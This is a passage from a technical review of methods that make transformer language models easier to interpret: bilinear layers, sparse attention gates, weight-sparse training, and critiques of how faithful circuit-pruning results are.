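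The bilinear version ended with a loss about 0.05 nats higher than the control's, and the gap was still shrinking. Removing normalization from GPT-2 Small raised its loss on The Pile by roughly the same amount. The result is encouraging for a single attempt on one GPU with about 0.013 percent as much text as the original training, and TinyLlama is a much more modern design than GPT-2. But Pearce and colleagues measured only the converted model's loss and did not decompose its layers, so it is unknown whether its eigenvectors are as few and as clear as those of a model trained with bilinear layers from the start, or how much can be learned from them about the original TinyLlama.

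### Signed Quadratic Shrink

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, tried to close the remaining gap by putting a mild activation function back. They argue that a quadratic function is hard to train, because its slope is tiny for small inputs and very large for large ones. Their function, Signed Quadratic Shrink, limits the gate as its input grows:

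$$\sigma(z) = \frac{z - c\,\text{sgn}(z)}{1 + \lambda |z|}, \qquad c = 0.01,\ \lambda = 0.5$$

Here $\text{sgn}(z)$ is 1 for positive inputs and zero, and −1 for negative ones. An input of 0.1 gives 0.09, close to the 0.1 that a bilinear layer would use. An input of 1 gives 0.66, an input of 10 gives 1.67, and no input gives more than 2. The layer is therefore almost bilinear when the gate inputs are small. When they are very large, the gate is nearly constant and the layer's output grows only in proportion to $Wx$.

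On images, the function recovered most of the lost performance. For handwritten digits, the final loss was 0.083, compared with 0.143 for the bilinear model and 0.073 for SwiGLU. For clothing, the corresponding losses were 0.389, 0.567 and 0.361. There was much less accuracy to recover, since all three models classified about 97.8 percent of the digits correctly and the bilinear model was only about 2 percentage points behind SwiGLU on clothing.

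The evidence is weaker for language models. Abohwo and Mosen trained 4-layer models on TinyStories with a 128-dimensional residual stream, so small that their stories are barely coherent. Signed Quadratic Shrink had the lowest loss, 1.902, compared with 1.904 for SwiGLU and 1.907 for the bilinear model. Differences this small could easily come from the random starting weights, and the bilinear model was already so close to SwiGLU that there was hardly any gap for Signed Quadratic Shrink to close.

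Abohwo and Mosen then decomposed $W$ and $V$ as if the layer were bilinear. In the image classifiers, the most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear model, and they showed recognizable parts of digits and clothes. But because of the activation function, the sum of squares no longer equals the layer's output. For a gate input of 10, a bilinear layer would multiply by 10 and this one multiplies by 1.67, so the decomposition could be badly inaccurate for the inputs that activate the layer most strongly. Pearce and colleagues could discard most eigenvectors and check that a classifier still worked, because their decomposition reproduced the layer exactly. Abohwo and Mosen did not report a comparable test, so they have shown that the two kinds of layer learn similar weights, but not how accurately those weights describe what the new layer computes.

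## Making attention simpler and sparser

Attention is in one respect easier to analyze than an MLP, because once its attention weights are known, a head only averages and multiplies, so its output is a linear function of the tokens' vectors. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues used this property by training small transformers with attention layers but no MLPs. More recent work keeps the MLPs and removes most of the connections that attention makes between tokens.

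### Attention-only transformers

With one attention layer and no normalization, the whole model fits in one line. Let $t_i$ be a vector with a 1 at the vocabulary entry of the $i$-th token and zeros elsewhere. $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, $W_{OV}^h$ the product of head $h$'s output and value matrices, and $a_{ij}^h$ the weight that the head gives to token $j$ when it updates token $i$. The logits for the next token are

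$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^h\; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j$$

The first term depends only on the current token and handles pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". In the second term, the matrix $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ is a table that lists the effect of each attended token on each logit. A similar table, $W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E$, lists the attention score between each current token and each earlier one, where $W_{QK}^h$ combines the query and key matrices. If the model had MLPs, these tables would leave out everything that passes through a neuron.

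Together the two tables describe patterns of three tokens. For example, one head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind". The same head attends from "at" back to "keep" and raises the logit of "bay". But the effect of "keep" on the logits doesn't depend on which token attended to it, so the head must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind by reading the weights. They also found that most heads mainly copied: attending to a token raised the logit of that token or of similar ones. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads did this, by a measure based on eigenvalues.

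With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues say they understand such a model in the way one understands a huge linear regression, where the procedure is clear but nobody can hold the whole regression in mind.

A second attention layer can use what the first one wrote. Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads, which use this to continue repeated sequences. Suppose the text is A B C A B. A first-layer head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information forward, so the vector of C records that B preceded it. At the final B, a second-layer head attends to C because B preceded it, and raises C's logit.

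To test this account, they repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary language is no help, and the heads still attended to the right places. The weights also fitted the account, since the relevant tables strongly matched tokens with themselves. However, a software bug had distorted the diagram of which heads read from which. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so even this tiny model was less simple than it had seemed.

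Induction heads were discovered by studying attention-only models, but large models have them too. Barez and colleagues note that the principle is the same in models with more layers and MLPs, but the mechanism is more complex. Studying attention-only models can't reveal what MLPs contribute, and MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights. Elhage and colleagues expected their methods to explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads read from MLPs or write to them.

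### A gate for every pair of tokens

Attention-only models still use softmax, so the sum in the formula runs over every earlier token. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei et al., 2025) fine-tunes ordinary language models, MLPs included, until each head gives zero attention to almost all tokens. The technique comes from *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), which applied it to a transformer that predicts how objects in a scene will move, so that the transformer's connections would show which object affects which.

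The method adds a gate to every attention edge, which here means one head's connection between two tokens. During training, each gate opens or closes at random, with a probability that depends on the same query and key that determine the attention weight:

$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\text{sigmoid}(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, a_{ij}\, v_j$$

$A_{ij}$ is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed, $a_{ij}$ is the usual softmax weight, and $v_j$ is the value vector. The coin flip that sets the gate has no gradient, so training computes gradients through a smooth approximation called the Gumbel-softmax trick.

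The gates add no new weights, and a trained model can adapt to them easily. Suppose a query in GPT-2 Small has dot products of 32, 8 and 0 with three keys. Softmax divides these by 8 to get scores of 4, 1 and 0, then turns the scores into weights of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The gates open with probabilities of almost 1, almost 1 and 0.5. If fine-tuning lowers all three dot products by 20, to 12, −12 and −20, the softmax weights stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores. But the first gate is now almost always open and the other two are almost always closed, so the head passes on the first value vector with a weight of 0.936 and nothing from the other two.

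A token whose gate is closed can still affect other tokens' weights, because the softmax denominator includes every token. If the second dot product rose from −12 to −4, the second token's gate would still be closed 98 percent of the time, but the first token's weight would fall from 0.936 to 0.867. The denominator is a scale shared by all tokens, like the one in a normalization layer, and the gates do not remove it.

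To close gates, training minimizes the expected number of open ones, which is the sum of all the gate probabilities. Minimizing this alone would close every gate, so Draye and colleagues require the model's cross-entropy loss $L$ to stay at or below a target $\tau$. They enforce this with a multiplier $\lambda$ that changes during training:

$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\; \min_{\theta}\; \Big[\sum \text{sigmoid}(q_i \cdot k_j) + \lambda\,(L - \tau)\Big]$$

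The sum covers all layers, heads and pairs of tokens, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. $\lambda$ grows when the loss is above the target, so that training concentrates on prediction, and shrinks when the loss is below it, so that training closes more gates. In one run the loss spiked after about 100,000 steps, and the pressure to close gates eased until the model recovered. A penalty of fixed strength is harder to set. When Lei and colleagues made theirs too strong, their model lost all its connections.

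The usual sparsity penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, would not work on softmax attention because the weights are positive and always sum to 1, so every attention pattern would get the same penalty. A penalty that rewarded concentrated patterns would shrink the small weights without making them zero. Small weights can still carry information, since a weight of 0.01 on a value vector of length 100 contributes as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. For the same reason, setting small weights to zero after training is unsafe. Lei and colleagues point out that a prediction can depend on a token whose weight is nonzero but not the largest, so a cutoff can remove that token and keep irrelevant ones.

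Another option is to keep only the $k$ highest-scoring tokens for each query. Draye and colleagues object that imposing this limit on a trained model breaks it, and that no single $k$ suits every head and text. Most queries in their sparse GPT-2 have no open edges, whereas even $k = 1$ would keep one for every query. Sparsemax and bilinear attention avoid a fixed $k$ by replacing the attention function. Sparsemax is a relative of softmax that can give exact zeros, and bilinear attention drops softmax altogether.

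### Two-digit addition

To illustrate the effect of sparse attention, Draye and colleagues trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers. Each had four layers with one head per layer. One was ordinary, and the other had gates and a penalty of fixed strength. The vocabulary was the ten digits and the symbols "+", "=" and "?". Both models predicted the sums correctly, but in the ordinary one each token's information spread to every position, and the attention patterns were almost impossible to follow.

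The sparse model's attention patterns resemble addition by hand. For 47 + 38, the position for the last digit of the answer attends to 7 and 8 in the first layer, and the position for the digit before it attends to 4 and 3. In the second layer, the model attends to the carry, which raises 4 + 3 from 7 to 8. The sum 42 + 36 has no carry, and this second-layer connection is missing.

The attention patterns show where the digits go, but not how the model turns 7 and 8 into a 5 and a carry. That step happens inside a single position, presumably in an MLP. A gate depends on the key as well as the query, so if the key records whether there is a carry, a closed gate means "no carry". An analyst who traced only the open connections would miss that part of the algorithm. The evidence is attention patterns for several example sums. Removing the carry connection and checking whether the answer falls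 by ten would be a stronger test.

### Sparse versions of GPT-2 and OLMo-7B

In their main experiments, Draye and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText and fine-tuned OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on its original training data. For OLMo, they trained only a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights. They also rewarded each sparse model for matching the predictions of its original version, which made training more stable.

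| | GPT-2 Small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Loss of the original | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention edges left | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Open edges per token in each head | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| Training time on one GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 nats of their targets. The second-to-last row follows from the percentages if they count only the pairs the model allows, where a token attends to itself or an earlier token. Each head then has 2,080 possible edges in a 64-token text and 131,328 in a 512-token text. The two models' percentages are similar, but GPT-2 keeps about one edge for every 14 tokens in each head, while OLMo keeps slightly more than one per token. If each token attends to the same number of others, the percentage falls as texts get longer.

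The loss increases are relative to the original models, not to fine-tuned controls. This matters most for GPT-2, because ordinary fine-tuning on OpenWebText lowered the loss of Heimersheim's control by 0.129 nats. If fine-tuning helped as much here, training could have closed more gates while keeping the loss at its target, and sparsity itself would have raised the loss by several times the 0.02 nats in the table. The reward for matching the original's predictions may have limited this improvement. OLMo's fine-tuning text was not new to it, so its 0.04 nats is probably closer to the increase caused by sparsity.

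Sparse attention also reduced attention sinks, whereas removing normalization from GPT-2 Medium had left most of them in place. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token is concentrated in the first three layers and close to zero from the sixth layer on. A head with gates can close them all when it has nothing useful to copy.

Training on sequences of 64 tokens, roughly 50 words, is a serious limitation for GPT-2, which can process 1,024. The training doesn't reward a head for finding a name two paragraphs back, and a gate useful only in such cases incurs a penalty without lowering the loss. Draye and colleagues respond that most interpretability experiments use short texts, which is true of the tasks they tested.

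They also tried a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a window of 8,192 tokens. They fine-tuned a dense and a sparse version on the same 5 billion tokens, so this comparison does have a control. With about 0.4 percent of edges active, the sparse version found a fact hidden in a long text 91.9 percent of the time, against 91.8 percent for the dense one. On a similar test with a hidden passkey, the sparse version scored 92.2 percent and the dense one 92.5 percent. In texts that fill the window, 0.4 percent would still be about 16 edges per token in each head. Both tests involve finding a single item, so they don't show whether sparse attention can combine many pieces of a long text. The researchers did not look for circuits in this model.

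### Smaller circuits in the sparse models

To find circuits, Draye and colleagues used activation patching to rank each model's components by their effect on the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. They kept only the highest-ranked components, froze the rest, and counted how many they needed to preserve 90 percent of that difference.

In the first test, the model saw a string of letters followed by the same string without its last letter, and had to supply the missing letter. The original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads and the sparse version needed 9. Most of the 9 show the pattern of an induction head, with each token attending to a single earlier token at a fixed distance.

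They repeated the comparison on indirect object identification for both models. They also tested GPT-2 on completing "from the year 1363 to 13" with a later year, and OLMo on naming a function's argument in the function's documentation. Across these tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. For the main results, they ranked the components separately for each prompt, but using one ranking per task gave broadly similar results.

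The drop in circuit edges is less impressive given how few edges the sparse models have. Both models lost more than 99.5 percent of their edges, a reduction of over 200 times, so the circuits shrank by a smaller factor than the attention patterns as a whole. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found a similar effect in image classifiers after removing 70 or 90 percent of their weights. The circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, respectively, than those in the dense model, but slightly more nodes. Draye and colleagues' head counts also fell, so the shortage of edges doesn't fully explain their result, although heads fell by a much smaller factor than edges.

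A fine-tuned control would also help here, because the dense circuits come from the original models, which were not fine-tuned. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on a task roughly halved the task's circuit, but Zhang's control had slightly larger circuits than the original. Draye and colleagues fine-tuned on general text, not on the tasks, so it is hard to know which result applies. Halving could explain the smallest reductions, such as 1.4 times fewer heads, but not 97 times fewer edges.

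Draye and colleagues also studied attribution graphs, which trace a prediction through learned features instead of whole heads and MLPs. They built the graphs with cross-layer transcoders, networks trained to approximate the MLPs with sparse combinations of features. An arrow in such a graph shows that one feature influences another, but the influence may pass through dozens of heads. Across ten graphs for GPT-2, explaining 90 percent of an average arrow's strength required 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. Each graph took minutes instead of hours to calculate. Because the method holds attention weights fixed, a closed gate contributes exactly zero and needs no calculation, but the graphs also leave out the closed tokens' influence through the softmax denominator.

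One graph shows how the model completes 'The opposite of "large" is' with "small". In the sparse model, five heads carry 80 percent of the influence that features for largeness have on the prediction, compared with more than forty in the original. All five read from the position of "large" and write to the last position. Their keys respond to features for "opposite" and for size, and their queries to features for quoted words. These details are more useful than the counts because they show what the heads move and why they attend to "large".

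### What a smaller circuit is worth

The main argument for sparse attention is that a model with smaller circuits is easier to understand. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls the preference for small circuits a common convention and notes that researchers define a minimal circuit in several ways. Even when a circuit can't be shrunk by removing parts, a completely different circuit for the same behaviour can be smaller.

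Ranking components one at a time guarantees neither kind of minimality, so the measured circuit size depends partly on the search method. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, a careful manual study had assigned roles to 26 heads. Senthil Kumar's automated search of the unchanged model found 25 of them but returned more than twice as many heads in total. If the same happens in Draye and colleagues' comparison, the measured difference between dense and sparse models comes partly from how well a simple ranking works on each. That would still be useful to an analyst, but it would mean that the dense circuits are harder to find, not necessarily larger.

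Circuit size also depends on how much of the model's behaviour the circuit has to reproduce. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compared two versions of GPT-2 Small, one with ordinary extra training and one trained to resist small disturbances of its input. Reproducing 70 percent of the behaviour took 512 connections between components in the ordinary version and 1,000 in the other. The two were tied at 85 percent, and at 95 percent the ordinary version needed 16,000 connections and the other 2,000. Draye and colleagues' ratios all use a 90 percent threshold, and a different threshold could change them considerably.

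One clear advantage of small circuits is that researchers can test them thoroughly. A computer can try all 8,192 subsets of 13 connections, but not all $2^{400}$ subsets of 400. Senthil Kumar trained models to concentrate a chosen behaviour in as few connections between components as possible, and tested every subset of the connections in the 19 smallest circuits. Eleven of these circuits had no smaller subset that worked, while in the worst case, 3 of a circuit's 12 connections were enough. The parts of a small circuit can still depend on each other in complicated ways. Senthil Kumar removed connections in pairs from 48 circuits, and every circuit had some pairs whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects.

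The number of edges is also a poor measure of what passes along them. Each head in GPT-2 Small moves a vector of 64 numbers, which can hold several overlapping concepts, and the MLPs are as hard to analyze as before. If attention moves less information, the MLPs may even have to do more of the computation. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and spent about one researcher-day on each circuit they explained. A small circuit may also cover only one way of asking a question. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that models with sparse weights still use different circuits for different wordings of the same task. Nobody seems to have checked this for sparse attention, but the circuits that Draye and colleagues ranked prompt by prompt could have the same problem.

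Even a fully understood sparse circuit may be a new algorithm rather than a clearer view of the old one. The penalty favours whatever route needs the fewest connections, whether or not the original model used it. Barez and colleagues take the sparse models' good performance as a sign that many attention patterns may be redundant noise, but as with normalization, the original may still have used what the edited model learned to do without. Draye and colleagues say that training reorganizes the computation, and the sparse and dense GPT-2 share only 40 to 50 percent of their most important heads, so it is unclear how much of a sparse circuit exists in the original. In the addition example, the sparse model was trained separately from the ordinary one, so the carry found in it is no evidence that the ordinary model carries.

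## Training with nearly all weights set to zero

Gao and colleagues train GPT-2-style transformers while forcing nearly every weight to zero, including those in the embeddings and the biases. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so an analyst can follow its connections one by one. Sparse attention removes most connections between tokens, but each remaining connection still carries a whole vector, and the MLPs stay dense.

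### Why zeros are easier to read than small weights

Dense networks contain many connections that serve no purpose. With superposition, a neuron that responds to one feature also responds slightly to any other feature whose direction overlaps with it. Researchers call the resulting connections interference weights. A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, demonstrated an interference weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the loss. Among the virtual weights between components, helpful and harmful ones occurred at every size, so an analyst can't find the important connections by looking for the largest weights. Removing the least effective 70 percent of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats.

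A weight that is exactly zero has no effect, so there is no need to judge whether it matters. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post about this work, this certainty is the main advantage over other ways of limiting connections. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability.

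Setting nearly all weights to zero also makes the choice of coordinates in the residual stream matter. Gao and colleagues call these coordinates channels. In a dense model, one can rotate the coordinates and adjust the matrices without changing the predictions, but doing this to a sparse model would fill its matrices with nonzero numbers, violating the training rule. A concept spread over many coordinates would need many weights to write and read it, so training favours concepts that occupy one coordinate or a few.

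### Keeping only the largest weights

Each training step applies an ordinary update, then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, suppose only two of a matrix's four weights can be nonzero. If the update gives 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the matrix becomes 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. If the next update changes these to 0.8, −0.4, 0.45 and 0, the third weight replaces the second. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again because the optimizer still computes gradients for it. But it starts from zero at every step, so a single update has to make it larger in absolute value than one of the weights being kept.

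The network starts dense, and the share of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training, or over the first 80 percent for the largest and sparsest models. As weights are removed, the learning rate has to rise in inverse proportion to the square root of the number remaining. Without that adjustment, starting dense brought no benefit. The procedure also keeps at least four nonzero weights for every neuron and attention channel where possible, so that fewer of them permanently stop activating.

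A milder limit applies to activations. Each time a layer reads from the residual stream, computes, or writes back to it, the model keeps only the quarter of the values with the largest magnitudes. The residual stream itself has no such limit. Some activation sparsity made circuits smaller for a given loss, but too much made them larger.

The models use RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm to preserve zeros. LayerNorm subtracts the average, which usually makes a zero coordinate nonzero, and folding that subtraction into the next matrix would replace the matrix's zeros with small nonzero numbers. RMSNorm only divides the vector by its size and multiplies each coordinate by a gain. Folding the gain into the next matrix rescales the nonzero weights and keeps the zeros, but the division remains a separate step.

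The model keeps one part dense, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. The table adds a score for each possible next token based only on the current one, so the sparse weights don't have to memorize which tokens tend to follow which. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each has an obvious meaning. The training text is Python code written by two OpenAI models, and 10 billion of its 35 billion tokens are deliberately simple and repetitive. Most of the sparse models have 8 layers and 2,048 channels.

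### Finding the circuit for a task

In these models, a node is one neuron, one coordinate of an attention head's query, key or value, or one residual channel at a point where a layer reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel forms a circuit with 3 nodes and 2 edges. Circuit studies of ordinary models often use larger nodes, such as a whole attention head or MLP.

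Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, a variable starts out as a set or a string, and the model later has to follow its name with ".add" or "+=". Others involve telling a "for" loop from a "while" loop or a list from a dictionary.

For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest set of nodes that still does the job. Every node $i$ gets an adjustable number $\tau_i$ and stays in the circuit if that number is positive. The algorithm freezes all other nodes at their average activation over the training text, and it minimizes

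$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of a node. The jump from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the algorithm substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve. After the search, it adjusts the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 percent for the right answer. It also rescales and shifts the final logits to fit the task, a step that Gao and colleagues aren't sure is justified in principle.

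Each circuit has to use the same nodes for every prompt and token position. Gao and colleagues consider this a major strength, since many other methods produce a separate circuit for each input. Finding such circuits takes 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task to search for good settings.

### Circuit size and capability

Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than those in a dense model with similar pretraining loss. The ratio was roughly the same for stricter and looser task losses. As with sparse attention, some of this reduction could be because the sparse model has fewer edges overall.

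If a model's total number of weights stays fixed and more of them become zero, its circuits shrink but its pretraining loss rises, so it becomes less capable. Gao and colleagues plotted loss against circuit size and found that wider models improve this trade-off. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had both a lower loss and smaller circuits. It has more possible positions for those weights and fewer nonzero weights per neuron. Longer training lowered the loss but generally enlarged the circuits.

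The improvement with width has held only over a limited range. In the abstract of their paper for the 2026 ICML conference, Gao and colleagues still describe it as a challenge to scale past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Barez and colleagues gave the same assessment in November 2026.

### How a sparse model closes a string

The quote-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and Gao and colleagues could draw it in full. In the Python code for this task, the tokenizer joins an opening parenthesis and the quotation mark after it into one token. The double-quote and single-quote versions of this token have embeddings that write to different residual channels.

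Two neurons in the first MLP read these channels. One is positive for both kinds of quote, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote.

An attention head in layer 10 then moves the information to the end of the string. Its key comes from the detector and its value from the classifier. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends wherever the detector is active. For example, if the opening quote gets an attention score of 8 and nine other tokens get 0, the quote receives 99.7 percent of the attention, and the head outputs almost exactly the classifier's value. A positive output raises the double quote's logit, and a negative output raises the single quote's.

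Gao and colleagues used their general training text to test the claim that the query is constant. Fixing the query at one value raised the loss by 0.000026 nats, compared with 0.000147 for switching it off. Treating the query as constant is a good simplification, but it leaves out variation that accounts for about a sixth of the query's effect.

The two neurons, the query-key pair and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think somebody could have found this circuit by reading weights, without knowing the task in advance. One node that carries the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere, including in ordinary code. Gao and colleagues chose this node as an example because its meaning is clear, and other nodes in the circuit have less consistent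 meanings.

### Counting brackets by averaging

In another task, the model must close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested. An attention head in layer 2 has a value channel that is active on opening brackets. The head's query is nearly zero, so it attends to all tokens about equally and outputs the average of that channel, which the model uses as a measure of nesting depth. A head in layer 4 writes "close two brackets" only when this average exceeds a threshold.

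An average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give 0.1, but among 200 tokens they give 0.01. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long nested list would make the model close only one bracket, and the unpruned model did. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when a code comment before the list contained unmatched brackets. Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists. Predicting an unexpected failure of the unpruned model is stronger evidence for an explanation than a low loss in the pruned one.

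This circuit is much less isolated than the one for quotes. The simplified diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the channels involved have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The diagram also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with another 1,217 edges. To simplify the circuit, Gao and colleagues removed parts that seemed redundant and strengthened others to compensate. For instance, one attention layer seemed only to amplify the depth signal from the layer before it. Replacing its contribution with a multiple of that signal raised the loss by 0.0007 nats, while switching the layer off raised it by 0.004. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition if an analyst uses it freely.

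The third circuit that Gao and colleagues explained tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, another head finds that place by matching the names and copies the type from it. This explanation is only partial. Gao and colleagues also picked all three tasks because the circuits looked simple.

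### Circuits that the full model does not use

In February 2026, Jacob Drori published a replication that casts doubt on the pruning method. Drori trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories and pruned them on three tasks: choosing a pronoun to match a name, choosing between "him" and "her" in a simplified version of indirect object identification, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. The main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits, mostly held up. It held on both pronoun tasks, but on the question task only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes instead of edges, so the circuits aren't smaller simply because the sparse models have fewer nonzero weights.

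The circuits also looked interpretable, but several tests showed that they could misrepresent the model. In the first, Drori replaced the pronoun task with a nonsense task in which "is" must follow a male name and "when" a female name. The model had never learned such a rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with more than 95 percent accuracy. The pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so pruning does distinguish the two tasks. However, a small circuit with a low loss does not prove that the model performs the task that way.

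Another circuit, for the pronoun task, left out an attention pattern that the full model uses, in which one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. Pruning had deleted all the query and key nodes, so in the circuit this head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because it kept only value channels that were strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, and averaging them over the text gave a weaker copy of the name's signal. An analyst who studied only this circuit would conclude that the model doesn't attend selectively to the name.

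Some nodes changed meaning between the pruned and full models. One was negative on female names in the pruned model and positive on male names in the full model. Another indicated the gender of the first name in the pruned model, but in the full model its value at the last token did not depend on the first name. Labels for these nodes based on the pruned model's activations would be wrong for the full model.

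One test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the answer is "him". All the prompts used for pruning named one man and one woman, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The second rule always fails when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender prompts, so it can't have relied on that rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

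### How normalization rewards a weak circuit

The final normalization layer explains some of these results. Deleting nodes usually makes the residual vector smaller, so the layer amplifies whatever remains more than it does in the full model.

For example, suppose ten nodes each add 0.2 in the direction that raises the correct logit, and the rest of the vector is perpendicular to that direction and has length 10. Dividing the vector by its total length leaves a component of $2/\sqrt{2^2+10^2} = 0.196$ in the correct direction. If pruning keeps only one of the ten nodes and shrinks the rest of the vector to length 1, the component is $0.2/\sqrt{0.2^2+1^2}$, which is also 0.196. The remaining node then appears to produce the whole effect, although it supplied only a tenth of it in the full model.

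Drori prevented this extra amplification by recording the full model's normalization scales and using them in the pruned model. The circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. They did better on same-gender prompts in the larger of two sparse models but worse in the smaller one, so the extra amplification is only part of the problem. The pruning algorithm of Gao and colleagues also rescales the final logits, which could strengthen a weak circuit even when the normalization scales are fixed.

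Another reason Drori's circuits may be less faithful than those of Gao and colleagues is that Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average values. Drori chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits. With averages, even a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name would have required around 100 nodes. Drori later suggested, however, that averages might have been the better choice.

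Drori also limits the conclusion to the pruning algorithm. Sparse training could still produce models that are easier to understand, and a better search could reveal how they work. No one has yet tested whether the sparse models would still have smaller circuits under such a search.

### What the tests of faithfulness leave open

Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fall short of a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. Under this standard, if an explanation treats two activation values as meaning the same thing, swapping them shouldn't affect performance. If it treats a node as irrelevant, replacing the node's value with any other value it takes on ordinary text shouldn't affect performance either.

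To test the first demand, they allowed each node in a circuit only two values, roughly "on" and "off". This worked for some tasks but not all. The bracket counter, for example, needs separate values for no list, a flat list and a nested list. In early experiments on the second demand, replacing the values of irrelevant nodes with values from ordinary text was much harder than replacing them with their averages.

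They still defended averaging, arguing that pushing a network into unusual states should harm its performance far more often than help it. That is reasonable for nodes deleted at random, but a pruning algorithm chooses which nodes to delete and can search for the rare combinations that help. Drori's nonsense task shows that such combinations exist, at least when deleted nodes are set to zero. Gao and colleagues also showed that deleting the circuit severely impairs the full model, so the full model needs those nodes. However, the nodes may play a different role there than in the pruned model.

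Other researchers have found similar problems with circuit searches in general. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) used 14 tasks with a known reference circuit and ran four search methods 30 times on each. Even among circuits of the same size found by the same method, the usual faithfulness scores sometimes ranked a worse circuit above a better one.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models to predict steps in simple mathematical proofs. They measured overlap between circuits on a scale from 0 to 1. A dense model and one with 75 percent of its weights set to zero had an overlap of 0.163 in their highest-ranked groups of connections, compared with 0.155 for random selection. Many attention heads had tied importance scores, and the overlap between the two models' most important heads was 0.67 when Sheng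 and Fu broke ties by position but 0.03 when they broke them at random.

Their circuits did have some predictive value. In the sparse model, they deleted the nodes that appeared in circuits for proofs combining several rules but not in circuits for the individual rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed above 99 percent. So a circuit can contain parts that matter specifically for a behaviour, even though other circuits might also explain it.

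Sparse training at GPT-2 Small's size has given mixed results. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of that size with 68 percent of the weights in its layers set to zero and tested it on four standard tasks. On two of them, indirect object identification and completing function documentation, deleting the supposed circuit had almost no effect or even improved performance. This is weak evidence against the original method, because Yan and colleagues set 68 percent of the weights to zero rather than 99.9 percent and did not limit the activations. They trained this model as a comparison for their own method, which approximates each matrix of an existing model by the product of two sparse ones. The model produced by their method had about the same loss, 3.44 nats against 3.45, and its circuits passed the deletion test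 on all four tasks.

### Explaining one weight at a time

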